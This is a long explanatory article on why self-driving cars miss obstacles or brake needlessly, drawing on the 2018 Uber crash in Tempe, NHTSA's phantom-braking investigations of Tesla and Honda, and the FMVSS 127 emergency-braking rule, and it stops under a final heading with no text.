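# Why self-driving cars find it hard never to hit an obstacle

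## What does a car have to do to avoid hitting things?

Obstacle avoidance means noticing what lies in the car's path and then slowing, stopping or steering around it in time. Self-driving cars do hit things, and they also brake for things that are harmless or absent. These failures are surprising because the task seems to need only one rule, to stop if something is in the way, whereas merging into heavy traffic and guessing what another driver is about to do take judgement. A self-driving car also measures distances to within centimetres and has a computer that doesn't tire, so it might be expected to avoid obstacles better than a person can.

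Avoiding obstacles feels simple to human drivers because their eyes and brains do most of the work of recognizing an obstacle before they are aware of it. A car's sensors produce only numbers, such as the brightness of a patch of an image or the travel time of an echo. Software has to work out from those numbers what is there and whether the car needs to avoid it, while the car keeps moving.

### From sensor to brake

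The *Vehicle Automation Report* from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes in detail how the self-driving software worked in an Uber test car that struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The hardware is old now, but self-driving software still usually follows the same sequence of steps.

The car first senses its surroundings with cameras, radars and lidar (a laser instrument that measures distance), which take new measurements many times a second. The software then detects objects by picking out patches or clusters of measurements that each appear to be one separate object. It classifies each object by putting it in a category. Uber's software had categories for vehicles, pedestrians and bicyclists, and used "other" for anything it could not identify. The car's software also tracks each object by linking detections from one moment to the next, which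 gives the object's speed and heading. Engineers call the software that does all this "perception".

The car next has to predict where each object will go. Uber's software gave most objects a goal based on their category (a vehicle in a travel lane would normally continue along that lane) and used the goal and the object's track to generate several possible paths. If one of those paths crossed the car's own, the planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed, changed the plan before a command went to the brakes.

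The order of these steps is less strict in practice, since tracking an object well helps to classify it, and vice versa. But each step uses the output of earlier ones, so their mistakes carry over. In *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, Kapse (2026) gives the example of a misclassified traffic light leading to a wrong path and possibly a collision. Kapse also points out that an object detector typically passes on a box and a label, but not the surrounding scene. A planner that receives the wrong label therefore has little information with which to correct it.

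Some developers no longer build the chain as separate programs. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing "end-to-end" neural networks, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Waymo, a robotaxi company whose cars have covered about 200 million miles with no human driver, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems do not meet its safety bar at the scale it operates. Waymo and its rivals each have a commercial interest in defending their own approach. Waymo has itself moved partway toward an end-to-end design. Its *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes one learned network that combines camera, lidar and radar data over time but still outputs identifiable objects. An end-to-end network, like the older chain, must brake for a pedestrian but not for the pedestrian's shadow, and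 when it gets this wrong, engineers have more trouble finding out why.

### What the sensors measure

A camera measures the brightness and colour of the light that arrives from each direction. A car therefore relies on cameras to tell a red light from a green one and to read road signs. Cameras also supply fine detail. Waymo's current cars have 17-megapixel imagers (Waymo, 2026). A single camera does not measure distance, because a small object nearby and a large one far away can fill the same pixels. Software has to estimate distance from familiar sizes, from the way the image changes as the car moves, or from the slight difference between the views of two cameras side by side. Those estimates can be wrong, and Popular Science's *Why are ‘driverless’ cars still hitting things?* notes that objects sometimes appear closer or farther than they are. The software also has to estimate speed by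 comparing one image with the next.

A lidar measures distance directly by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections. Light takes half a microsecond to reach an object 75 m away and return. Millions of these measurements make up a point cloud, a three-dimensional set of dots on the surfaces around the car. Lidar works in the dark because it supplies its own light. It does not measure colour, and the strength of the reflection is the only information a dot carries about what the surface is made of. An ordinary pulsed lidar does not measure speed either. *RaMOD* (2026), a paper on detecting moving objects, explains that cameras and lidars generally get motion from changes over time, whereas radar measures part of it directly.

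A radar measures distance by timing the echoes of radio waves, and speed by the Doppler effect, in which the echo's frequency rises when the gap to an object is closing and falls when it is opening. This speed measurement covers only motion towards or away from the radar, so a pedestrian walking straight across the road ahead shifts the echo about as much as a parked car would. Radar also has lower resolution than cameras and lidar, which limits how well it can classify what it detects, according to the review *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025). Popular Science gives the example that radar cannot distinguish an old tyre from a living animal. The radars on the Uber car alternated between a narrow scan, which covered 20 degrees and reached 180 m, and a wide one, which covered 90 degrees and reached 65 m.

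Cameras, radar and lidar have complementary strengths, so many developers combine all three, which they call sensor fusion. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), a survey, rates accuracy in measuring distance as very high for lidar, high for radar and moderate for cameras, but cameras are still the natural choice for recognising objects and signs. Bad weather and glare weaken each sensor differently.

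None of the three sensors measures mass or stiffness, which largely determine what happens on contact. A cardboard box and a concrete block of the same size and colour can produce much the same image and point cloud. People who build off-road robots run into this problem constantly. Software that goes by shape alone may rate tall grass as about as hard to cross as rocks, according to *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (2025). In *Feeling the Force*, Khizar, Laconte and colleagues (2025) observe that methods based on cameras and lidar infer how far a plant will give way and never measure it. To get a measurement, they stretched a wire across the front of a small robot and drove it into plants at walking pace. A sapling pushed back with a force that peaked at about 3 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 grams, and then yielded. A car on a road cannot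 run that test first, so its software has to judge from appearance what a collision would do to the car and to the object, which depends heavily on classifying the object correctly.

### Driver assistance, emergency braking and automated driving

Evidence about how cars handle obstacles comes from several kinds of system, and the same mistake means something different in each.

Driver assistance steers or controls the speed, but a human driver must keep watching the road. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, says the more capable version, Level 2, supplies both speed and steering input but requires the driver to stay fully engaged. Popular Science put Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving roughly at this level because drivers still had to keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. The driver is supposed to notice any obstacle the system misses.

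An automated driving system, such as the one in a robotaxi, does all the driving without needing a human driver, within the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions engineers built it for. They call these conditions its operational design domain. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an engineering society, defines levels from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation) and counts Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving systems. Such a system must handle crash avoidance itself. Waymo adds an independent collision avoidance system that can slow or stop the car if the main one does not respond, and no passenger has to step in.

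SAE does not count automatic emergency braking as driving automation, because the system intervenes only for a moment and leaves the driving to whoever was doing it. The eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the text of the US federal rule, defines it as a system that detects an imminent collision and controls the brakes "to avoid or mitigate the collision". The system can therefore help even when the car crashes, for example by slowing it from 40 mph to 15 mph before it hits a wall.

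Nearly every new car in the United States now has automatic emergency braking. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from the insurer-funded research institute IIHS, reports that 20 manufacturers have kept a pledge to fit it to at least 95% of their vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. A system could qualify under the pledge by taking 10 mph off the car's speed in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph. Standard No. 127 is much stricter. A car must stop short of a stationary vehicle without any help from the driver, from any speed between about 6 and 50 mph. Manufacturers have until 2029 to comply, but *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, a November 2026 press release from the regulator, NHTSA, proposes moving the deadline to 2031. It cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact consistently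 at high speed and in low light. Those tests involved vehicles and pedestrians, the obstacles that engineers have studied most.

### False alarms and misses

Any of these systems can make two kinds of error. A false alarm, or false positive, is in the NTSB's words the "detection of a hazardous situation when none exists". A miss, or false negative, is a failure to report a hazard that is there. According to *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), false alarms lead to phantom braking, which is sudden braking with no real hazard ahead, and misses lead to a failure to react.

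Standard No. 127 includes tests for both missed obstacles and false alarms. The car must not touch the stationary vehicle or the pedestrian mannequin, and it must drive over a steel plate, like those road crews lay across trenches, without appreciable automatic braking. The plate is 2.4 m by 3.7 m and 25 mm thick. Braking unnecessarily can cause a crash if someone is following closely, so a designer cannot simply set the software to brake whenever it is unsure.

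### How early the decision has to come

A moving car needs room to stop, and the room it needs fixes the latest moment at which the software can make up for lost time. The stopping distance is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed in metres per second, t is the delay in seconds between the first detectable sign of the obstacle and the bite of the brakes, and a is the deceleration in metres per second squared. The first term is the distance the car covers at full speed during the delay. The second follows from the fact that a car braking steadily takes v/a seconds to stop and averages half its initial speed while doing so.

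The first two rows below assume a delay of 0.5 s and a deceleration of 7 m/s², about 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity. That deceleration is firm braking on a dry road, and it was the most that Uber's system would apply. The other two rows each change one of these values.

| Case | During the delay | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (11.2 m/s), dry road | 5.6 m | 8.9 m | 14.5 m |
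| 65 mph (29.1 m/s), dry road | 14.5 m | 60.3 m | 75 m |
| 65 mph, dry road, delay of 0.9 s | 26.2 m | 60.3 m | 86 m |
| 65 mph, wet road (2.4 m/s²) | 14.5 m | 176 m | 190 m |

A car at 65 mph is going 2.6 times as fast as one at 25 mph, but it needs nearly seven times the distance to brake, because braking distance is proportional to the square of speed. The wet-road figure uses the friction value that Vassilev and colleagues chose for wet asphalt, which is a third of their value for dry asphalt.

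A reaction time of half a second is somewhat optimistic. Vassilev and colleagues cite averages of 0.82 to 0.93 s for Google's and Mercedes-Benz's automated cars in California, with a wide spread. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) allows a full second, because the brakes still have to act after the car has classified and tracked a new road user, which may take 0.4 s or less. The formula also assumes that the car reaches full braking instantly. Uber's system capped the rate at which deceleration could increase at 5 m/s³, so it would have needed 1.4 s to reach its maximum. At 65 mph, that gradual start adds about 20 m to the stopping distance.

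A car that relies on stopping must therefore be able to stop in less than the distance at which its sensors can reliably detect an obstacle. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023), a paper on landing aircraft, states this constraint formally and subtracts the distance travelled during the computing delay from the distance available. The lidar on the Uber car had a range of a little over 100 m. Suppose a similar lidar detects an object at 100 m while the car is doing 65 mph on a dry road. Full braking has to begin 60 m from the object, which leaves 40 m, or 1.4 s, for everything between the first detection and the brakes. If processing and applying the brakes take half a second, they have to start at least 75 m away. At that distance, a box 30 cm wide spans less than a quarter of a degree, under half the width of the full moon. The software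 must establish from a patch of that size that the box is real, in the lane and worth stopping for.

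## Why not brake for everything the sensors report?

A car that braked for every object its sensors reported would rarely hit anything, but it would keep stopping for shadows and steel plates. Needless braking also causes harm, so designers have to decide how strong the evidence of an obstacle must be before the car brakes.

### The braking threshold

Suppose the software estimates that an object ahead is a real hazard with probability p. If the car brakes and the object is harmless, the needless braking does an average amount of harm, L_false. If the car carries on and the object is a real hazard, the harm is L_miss. The expected harm of braking is then (1 − p)·L_false, and the expected harm of carrying on is p·L_miss. The car should brake when carrying on is worse:

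p·L_miss > (1 − p)·L_false

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > L_false / (L_false + L_miss)

This assumes that braking for a real hazard prevents all the harm. If it is too late to avoid the crash, L_miss should include only the harm that braking can still prevent.

If needless braking did no harm, L_false and the threshold would both be zero, and the car should brake for everything. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%, so the car should brake even when the software is 98% sure that nothing dangerous is there. If a miss is only ten times as bad, the threshold rises to about 9%.

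No single threshold suits every object. L_miss is very large for a child and close to zero for an empty crisp packet, so the software has to estimate what the object is as well as whether it exists. L_false depends on how hard the car brakes and on who is behind it. Engineers may never write down L_miss or L_false, but any rule for when to brake implies a ratio between them, even a rule found by trial and error.

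### What needless braking costs

When a car brakes for a false alarm, the driver behind may not stop in time. If that driver copies the front car's braking exactly, but after a delay, the gap between the cars shrinks by the speed the front car loses multiplied by the delay. With a delay of 1.5 s, braking from 65 mph to a standstill shrinks the gap by 44 m. A driver following one second behind has only 29 m and hits the front car. If the front car slows by just 20 mph and then carries on, the gap shrinks by 13 m and the cars do not touch. The harm from a false alarm therefore depends heavily on how much speed the car loses before the software or the driver corrects the mistake.

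Each time a car brakes without a visible reason, the driver behind has to react, and drivers often leave too little room. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, which set out the US braking rule in 2024, counts nearly 2.2 million police-reported rear-end crashes involving light vehicles in 2019. These crashes killed 1,798 people and injured 574,000, though most had ordinary causes.

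False alarms also make drivers trust the system less. A driver whose car keeps braking for nothing may switch the system off, if the car allows it, and then it can't help in a real emergency. This loss of trust builds up over months of driving and depends on how many of the car's interventions seem pointless to the driver, so it can't be seen in the harm done by any single braking event.

### Why most brakings can be needless

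Real hazards are rare compared with harmless things that resemble them. Suppose a car meets one real hazard and 1,000 harmless look-alikes in every 1,000 miles. Even if its software almost never misses a real hazard and mistakes only 1% of the look-alikes for hazards, the car will brake about 11 times over that distance, and ten of those times it will brake for something harmless.

The table shows what happens as the software improves, with the same mix of hazards and look-alikes.

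| False alarm rate per look-alike | Needless brakings per 1,000 miles | Share of all brakings that are needless |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 9% |

The figures are invented, and hazards that call for emergency braking are probably rarer than one every 1,000 miles. If there were only one every 100,000 miles, with as many look-alikes per mile as before, the software with the 1% rate would brake needlessly 1,000 times for each real hazard.

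In the original example, an object that sets off the alarm has a 1 in 11 chance of being real, or about 9%. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the formula sets the threshold at 1%, so the car should brake all 11 times, because ten false alarms do 10 units of harm and one miss does 100. But a person who drives 12,000 miles a year would sit through 120 needless brakings, and many people would not put up with that. If they turn the system off, they are back to 100 units of harm per 1,000 miles. To keep drivers from turning it off, a designer may have to accept some extra misses in exchange for fewer false alarms, or find a more reliable way to tell real hazards from look-alikes.

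### Waiting for another look

The usual way to cut false alarms is to wait for more evidence. Random noise that looks like an obstacle in one frame (a single set of sensor measurements) will probably be gone in the next, but a real obstacle will still be there.

Suppose the software brakes only if it detects a hazard in at least three out of five frames. If a look-alike has an independent 1% chance of causing a false detection in each frame, the chance of three or more in five is about 1 in 100,000. If the software judges each look-alike on one set of five frames, needless braking falls from ten times per 1,000 miles to about once per 100,000 miles. If the software has a 95% chance of detecting a real hazard in each frame, it will still brake for that hazard 99.9% of the time. Requiring detection in all five frames would be a mistake, because the software would then miss the same hazard nearly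 a quarter of the time.

Waiting for more frames before braking uses up stopping distance. At ten frames a second, 0.4 s passes between the first frame and the fifth, and a car at 65 mph covers nearly 12 m in that time. In the earlier example of a lidar that detects a box at 100 m, the car had about 25 m to spare on a dry road after allowing half a second for processing and applying the brakes. Waiting for the fifth frame uses up almost half of that. On a wet road where the car can brake at 5 m/s², it would need about 99 m to stop, so it would have almost nothing to spare even without the wait. A car braking at 7 m/s² that starts 12 m too late to stop in time is still doing nearly 30 mph when it reaches the object. Uber's test cars in 2018 held back hard braking for a whole second while the software checked whether the hazard was real, which at 65 mph would use up 29 m.

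Designers can recover some of this distance by braking gently while the software determines whether there is an obstacle. One second of braking at 2 m/s² slows a car travelling at 65 mph by about 4.5 mph. The car travels a metre less during that second and needs 8 m less to stop afterwards, so it recovers 9 of the 29 m that a second of waiting adds to the stopping distance. If the object turns out to be nothing, the gap to the car behind has shrunk by about 3 m. Gentle braking keeps L_false low, so it makes sense at a lower probability than full braking does.

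Waiting works only if the errors change from frame to frame, and many don't. A shadow on the road is in the same place a tenth of a second later and looks almost the same from 3 m closer. If the software mistakes it for an obstacle in one frame, it will probably do so in the next four. Suppose that in the running example, nine of the ten false alarms per 1,000 miles come from random noise and one comes from something like a shadow. Requiring five frames to agree removes nearly all of the nine, but the tenth remains, and half of the car's braking is still needless. Adding more frames doesn't help until the car is close enough for the shadow to look different, and by then it may be too close to stop for a real object.

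### Phantom braking in Teslas

Tesla drivers made the most complaints about phantom braking. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years, after complaints rose from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314 six weeks later. The agency closed the case on 29 June 2026. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the closing document, counts 1,182 complaints to the agency and 25,731 reports held by Tesla. Without duplicates, the total is 25,900, or roughly one report for every 27 cars. The document lists no crashes or injuries.

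The drivers were using adaptive cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving at the time. NHTSA treated the problem as separate from Tesla's automatic emergency braking, which also sounds a warning when it acts. In a typical complaint, the car lost 10 to 20 mph at highway speed over one to three seconds, with no vehicle ahead in the lane. Many drivers mentioned a fast road, sunshine and shadows on the road surface, which fits the kind of error that persists from one frame to the next. The cars did not stop or leave their lane, and the driver usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking.

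NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data matched the company's mid-2021 switch from combining radar and cameras to using cameras alone, but it does not name a single cause. Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 aimed at the unexpected slowing. Incidents have since become rare, with 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026.

The updates probably explain a good part of that fall, though complaint counts can't show how much. NHTSA notes that complaints clustered around a recall, the opening of the investigation and press coverage. If publicity prompted complaints, they would also fall when it faded, whether or not the cars had improved.

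The agency closed the case because the hazard it could demonstrate was low. The cars kept to their lanes, and the gap to the vehicle behind did not shrink enough to cause a collision. This agrees with the arithmetic above, where a 20 mph slowdown shortens the gap behind by about 13 m. The low hazard also depended on an attentive driver with a foot near the accelerator. NHTSA says that closing the investigation is not a finding that no safety defect exists, and it reserves the right to act later.

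### Phantom braking in Hondas

The Honda complaints concern the company's automatic emergency braking, called the Collision Mitigation Braking System, and a small share of them allege crashes. NHTSA opened this investigation in the same month as the Tesla one, initially covering about 1.7 million vehicles. Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication, reported that in April 2024 the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis of about 3 million vehicles, including the Accord and the CR-V. NHTSA must complete an engineering analysis before it can demand a recall.

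By then the agency had 2,876 complaints, with 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might relate to the problem. Of these complaints, 1,294 had come directly to the agency, according to NHTSA's document on the upgrade. Honda suggested that some customers had "an inadequate understanding" of the system and its limits. Many owners told NHTSA that their dealer could not reproduce the braking or said it was normal. A dealer's failure to reproduce the fault is weak evidence that nothing was wrong, because a false alarm can depend on a particular combination of light, angle and surroundings that a technician is unlikely to encounter on a test drive.

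In January 2025 NHTSA moved a separate case to the same stage. It covers an estimated 295,125 Honda Insight and Passport vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records 475 reports, three of which allege a crash.

The Tesla investigation gathered nearly 40 times as many reports per car as the larger Honda one, but only the Honda reports include crashes. Companies collect complaints in different ways, so the ratio is approximate. The difference in crashes is probably due to how hard the cars brake. An emergency brake works as hard as it can because it acts at the last moment. Gear Crushers' *Honda Sued Over ‘Phantom Braking’ in CR-V and Accord* quotes a complaint from a 2019 CR-V owner who was driving at roughly 40 mph towards a green light on a clear road when the car braked hard. The owner felt "close to being rear ended". If a car brakes from 40 mph to a standstill and the driver behind reacts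 after 1.5 s, the gap between them shrinks by 27 m, but a one-second gap at that speed is only 18 m.

These crashes remain allegations, and emergency braking also prevents crashes. NHTSA cites an IIHS estimate that cars with the system have 50% fewer front-to-rear crashes. Even if all 47 alleged crashes happened as described, and owners didn't report many others, a fleet of 3 million cars would very probably have more crashes without the system. An owner whose car brakes hard on an empty road still has good reason to want it fixed.

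A jury has since found for Honda in an eight-year class action over the 2017–2019 CR-V and the 2018–2020 Accord, according to the Miami Herald's *Honda Wins 8-Year Phantom Braking Lawsuit Covering CR-V and Accord*. In July 2026 Honda sent dealers a bulletin telling them to install new braking software in the same model years, a job of about 20 minutes. The bulletin, *Product Update* (2026), attributes possible "unexpected vehicle deceleration" to "software programming issues". Honda had told NHTSA that the cause was customers' misunderstanding. Honda describes the campaign as a product update, not a recall. Gear Crushers reported that the larger NHTSA investigation was still open shortly before the 2026 trial, and the agency does not appear to have closed either Honda case since.

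### The US emergency braking rule

Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127) tests for both missed obstacles and needless braking, but it is mainly meant to prevent misses. NHTSA estimated in 2024 that the rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year. Most harmful crashes happen above 25 mph, faster than the speeds covered by carmakers' earlier voluntary pledge, and 77% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark.

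In the tests for misses, the car approaches a vehicle that is stopped, moving more slowly or braking, or a pedestrian who is crossing the road, standing in it or walking along it. The car must not touch the target in any run. Several of the pedestrian tests take place at night. Speeds go up to 80 km/h (50 mph) without help from the driver and up to 100 km/h (62 mph) when the driver brakes too.

Only two tests deal with false alarms, and the car travels at 80 km/h in both. In one, the steel plate lies flat in the car's path. Steel reflects radio waves strongly and a dark rectangle stands out in a camera image, so a crude system could mistake the plate for an obstacle. In the other, the car drives between two stationary dummy vehicles with 4.5 m between their nearest front wheels. The dummies are real obstacles that the sensors should detect, but neither is in the car's path, so the software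 has to work out where that path runs to pass the test.

Testers run both scenarios with and without a driver braking. In the runs with braking, they press the pedal 1.1 s before the car reaches the plate or the gap, hard enough to slow the car at about 0.4 g, where g is the acceleration of gravity. These runs check that the system does not mistake ordinary braking for the start of an emergency and add to it. Under the eCFR text, the car fails if the system adds 0.25 g or more to the deceleration from the driver's braking alone. That limit is about a third of firm braking, so a car can brake slightly when it shouldn't and still pass.

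A car could pass both tests and still brake on a real road when nothing is in the way. The standard requires a dry, clean surface with no rain or fog. Testers do not drive towards a low sun or under bridges and overhead signs, and they keep stationary objects other than the test objects at least 7.4 m from the car's path. These conditions make the results repeatable but leave out much of what causes false alarms. Many Tesla drivers complained of false alarms from shadows on sunny roads, and neither test includes a shadow on purpose.

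### The carmakers' objections

Carmakers objected mainly to the no-contact requirement. In 2024, their US trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, petitioned NHTSA to reconsider the rule, as did Toyota and Volkswagen. According to NHTSA's reply (NHTSA, 2024), petitioners asked the agency to allow contact at up to 10 km/h and to count a test as passed if the car succeeded in, for example, five runs out of seven. They also wanted permission to fit a switch that turns the system off.

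The Alliance pointed out that no vehicle in NHTSA's 2020 research had met all the requirements. In the agency's tests of 2023 models, one vehicle avoided the vehicle ahead at every speed and in every scenario, though not on every run of the hardest test. The Alliance also pointed to variation in when the brakes came on. In NHTSA's own tests of three vehicles at speeds of up to 40 km/h, this varied by at least 0.15 s.

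Because of that variation, a no-contact rule could lead to more false alarms. At 40 km/h a car travels 1.7 m in 0.15 s. If it plans to brake firmly and stop exactly at the target but starts 0.15 s late, it hits the target at about 17 km/h, which is too fast even for the relaxed rule the carmakers wanted. A manufacturer that must pass every run therefore has to add a margin by making the car brake earlier. The car must then decide from farther away, using fewer frames, when a human driver might still be planning to steer around the obstacle.

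NHTSA rejected these requests. It argued that the law lets it set standards that force carmakers to develop better technology, so it could set this one even if no current car passed every test. The best performer had not been built to meet the new rule and cost less than the average new car. Other cars were improving quickly. In IIHS tests at 70 km/h, the share of cars that avoided a stationary vehicle on every run rose from 10% for the 2023 model year to 56% for 2024. NHTSA also said that manufacturers control the variation between cars of the same model and have to allow for it under every safety standard.

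The agency also refused to allow a general off switch. The system may turn off in a few situations, such as when a driver selects a towing mode, and police forces may have a switch. Otherwise it must return to its normal setting each time the driver starts the car. This keeps drivers from disabling the system for good after a few false alarms. But a driver whose car brakes needlessly every week also has no lasting way to stop it, so it matters more that the false-alarm tests are limited.

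John Bozzella, the Alliance's president, called the agency's refusal "a disastrous decision" that would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the Alliance went to a federal appeals court in January 2025, three days before the Trump administration took office and froze new regulations. The case was put on hold the next month at the government's request and was still on hold in April 2026.

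As of late 2026, the 2029 deadline still stands because NHTSA has not finalized its proposed delay. The proposal keeps the no-contact requirement, but NHTSA is also asking for data on false-positive braking and the dangers of unexpected braking, so the balance between missed and needless braking may be debated again. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Two years earlier, the agency had cited rapid improvement in IIHS tests as evidence that 2029 was achievable, but those tests stopped at 70 km/h, below the speeds of the rule's hardest tests.

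*Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the proposal "an unnecessary delay". The group found it especially puzzling because the government is also speeding up the deployment of self-driving cars, which rely on automatic braking too.

### Needless stops with nobody at the wheel

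A Tesla driver could cancel a false alarm by pressing the accelerator, but a robotaxi has no driver, so its software has to recover from the mistake.

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had this problem across its whole fleet. NHTSA examined 7,632 reports of hard braking by Cruise cars and found ten crashes, with four injuries, according to Automotive Report's *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of General Motors’ Cruise*. In August 2024 Cruise agreed to recall all 1,194 of its robotaxis for unexpected braking, and it changed their perception, prediction and planning software. NHTSA closed the case after Cruise presented data showing that hard braking had become less common.

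These numbers give a rough estimate of L_false, about one crash per 760 reports of hard braking, though some of the braking may have been justified. If a miss always leads to a crash, and both crashes are equally bad, the car should brake whenever the chance of a real hazard exceeds about 0.13%. Missing a pedestrian is usually worse than being hit from behind, which would lower the threshold further. So if only crash harm mattered, a city robotaxi should brake even when a hazard is very unlikely. The estimate leaves out passengers thrown against their seat belts and traffic held up behind a stopped car.

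A car can get stuck in this way even when its sensors have made no mistake. In 2022, researchers at the University of California, Irvine tested the planning software in Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems, with PlanFuzz, a tool they built to search automatically for situations in which a planner behaves badly. They found that cardboard boxes and bicycles at the side of the road made vehicles stop permanently on empty roads and at intersections. In another test, cars failed to make a planned lane change because the software responded to a threat that did not exist.

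Ziwen Wan, the lead author, explained that developers have good reason to design cautious planners, but that the software can end up "overly conservative". The team also worried about sabotage, because anyone could block a road this way with a few boxes, and the software cannot determine whether they were left there on purpose. PlanFuzz is designed to find failures, so the study does not show how often they would happen in ordinary traffic, and commercial robotaxis in 2026 run different software. But the study identifies a cause of needless stops that waiting for more frames cannot remove. Every new frame would have confirmed that the boxes were there, but the planner was wrong to treat objects beside the road as a reason to stop.

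## How can a car detect something and still hit it?

A car that has detected an object still has to predict whether the object will be in its path when the car reaches it. If the software predicts this wrongly, or too late to stop, the car can hit something it detected several seconds earlier. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before it struck and killed her.

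### The crash in Tempe

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software. It was driving itself at about 45 mph, the speed limit, in the right-hand lane of a dry road with street lights. The 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the car's left, more than 100 m from the nearest crosswalk. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed.

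NTSB investigators used the car's recordings to reconstruct how the software classified the woman and predicted her path. The distances below are approximate, and most are calculated from the recorded speeds.

| Seconds before impact | Distance left | Category | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 107 m | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 100 m | Other (from lidar) | Stays still |
| 4.2 | 80 m | Vehicle | Stays still |
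| 3.9 | 74 m | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 to 52 m | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between staying still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | 50 m | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | 48 m | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 28 m | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 22 m | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |

For the first four seconds, none of these predictions crossed the car's path, so the planner did not respond to her. At 1.5 s before impact, the software detected an unknown object partly in the car's lane, treated it as stationary and planned to steer around it on the right. But the woman was walking to the right, and by 1.2 s she was fully in the car's path and the car could no longer steer around her.

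### Why the software did not expect her to cross

Uber's software predicted most movement from an object's category, but it assumed no typical behaviour for objects classed as "other". It assumed they would stay where they were, and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. This works for a bin or a road sign, but not for a person two lanes away who is walking towards the car's lane. At a normal walking pace of 1.4 m/s, she would cover nearly 8 m in 5.6 s, which is about the width of two lanes on that road, at about 4 m each.

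The software did not assume that a pedestrian would cross the road unless there was a crosswalk nearby. It could still predict a crossing elsewhere from a pedestrian's measured speed, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one. Uber knew that people crossed between junctions. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, according to the NTSB's final report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

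Each time the category changed, the software also stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Without them it could not tell how fast the woman was walking. Suppose a lidar measures position ten times a second, with a typical error of 10 cm. A person walking at 1.4 m/s moves 14 cm between measurements, and a speed calculated from two successive positions has a typical error of 1.4 m/s, as large as the walking speed. If the two positions are a full second apart, the error falls to 0.14 m/s, but a tracker that keeps restarting within a second never has two positions that far apart to compare.

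The NTSB does not explain why Uber designed the software this way. One plausible reason is that a change of category can mean the tracker has switched to a different object, and a speed calculated from the positions of two different objects would be wrong for both.

Keeping the history might not have been enough on its own. From 2.5 s to 1.5 s before impact, the software classified the woman as a bicycle without interruption, so it had up to a second of history. She would have moved more than a metre sideways in that time. The software still predicted that the bicycle would continue along the left lane, because that was the path it assigned to bicycles in a lane.

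### One second without braking

The software detected 1.2 s before impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had limited its braking to 7 m/s² and its jerk, the rate at which braking could build up, to 5 m/s³. If avoiding a collision required exceeding these limits, the software treated the situation as an emergency and began the one-second hold on braking, which Uber called "action suppression". During that second, the software also searched for another path, and the operator could take over. The software did not warn the operator that the hold had started.

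Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because false alarms might cause extreme manoeuvres. It had some reason to worry about traffic behind, because its records listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving cars in self-driving mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle had run into the back of the test car. The NTSB does not say whether needless braking caused any of these.

After the one-second wait, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that would avoid the collision completely. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. To stop from 43.2 mph within 22 m, the car needed to brake at about 8.5 m/s², slightly over Uber's limit. A second later it was doing 40.5 mph with about 3.5 m left, and needed to brake at 46 m/s², nearly five times the acceleration of gravity. Any obstacle that stays in the way becomes harder to avoid during the wait,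 because the car gets closer. So if braking within the limits couldn't prevent a collision at the start of the second, the software would never brake hard for it.

Uber was relying on the operator to step in. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about 6 s until about 1 s before the crash. She began to steer 0.02 s before impact and braked 0.7 s after it. The NTSB gave her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

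Uber's system turned off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever the car was driving itself. The two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands.

### What earlier or harder braking would have done

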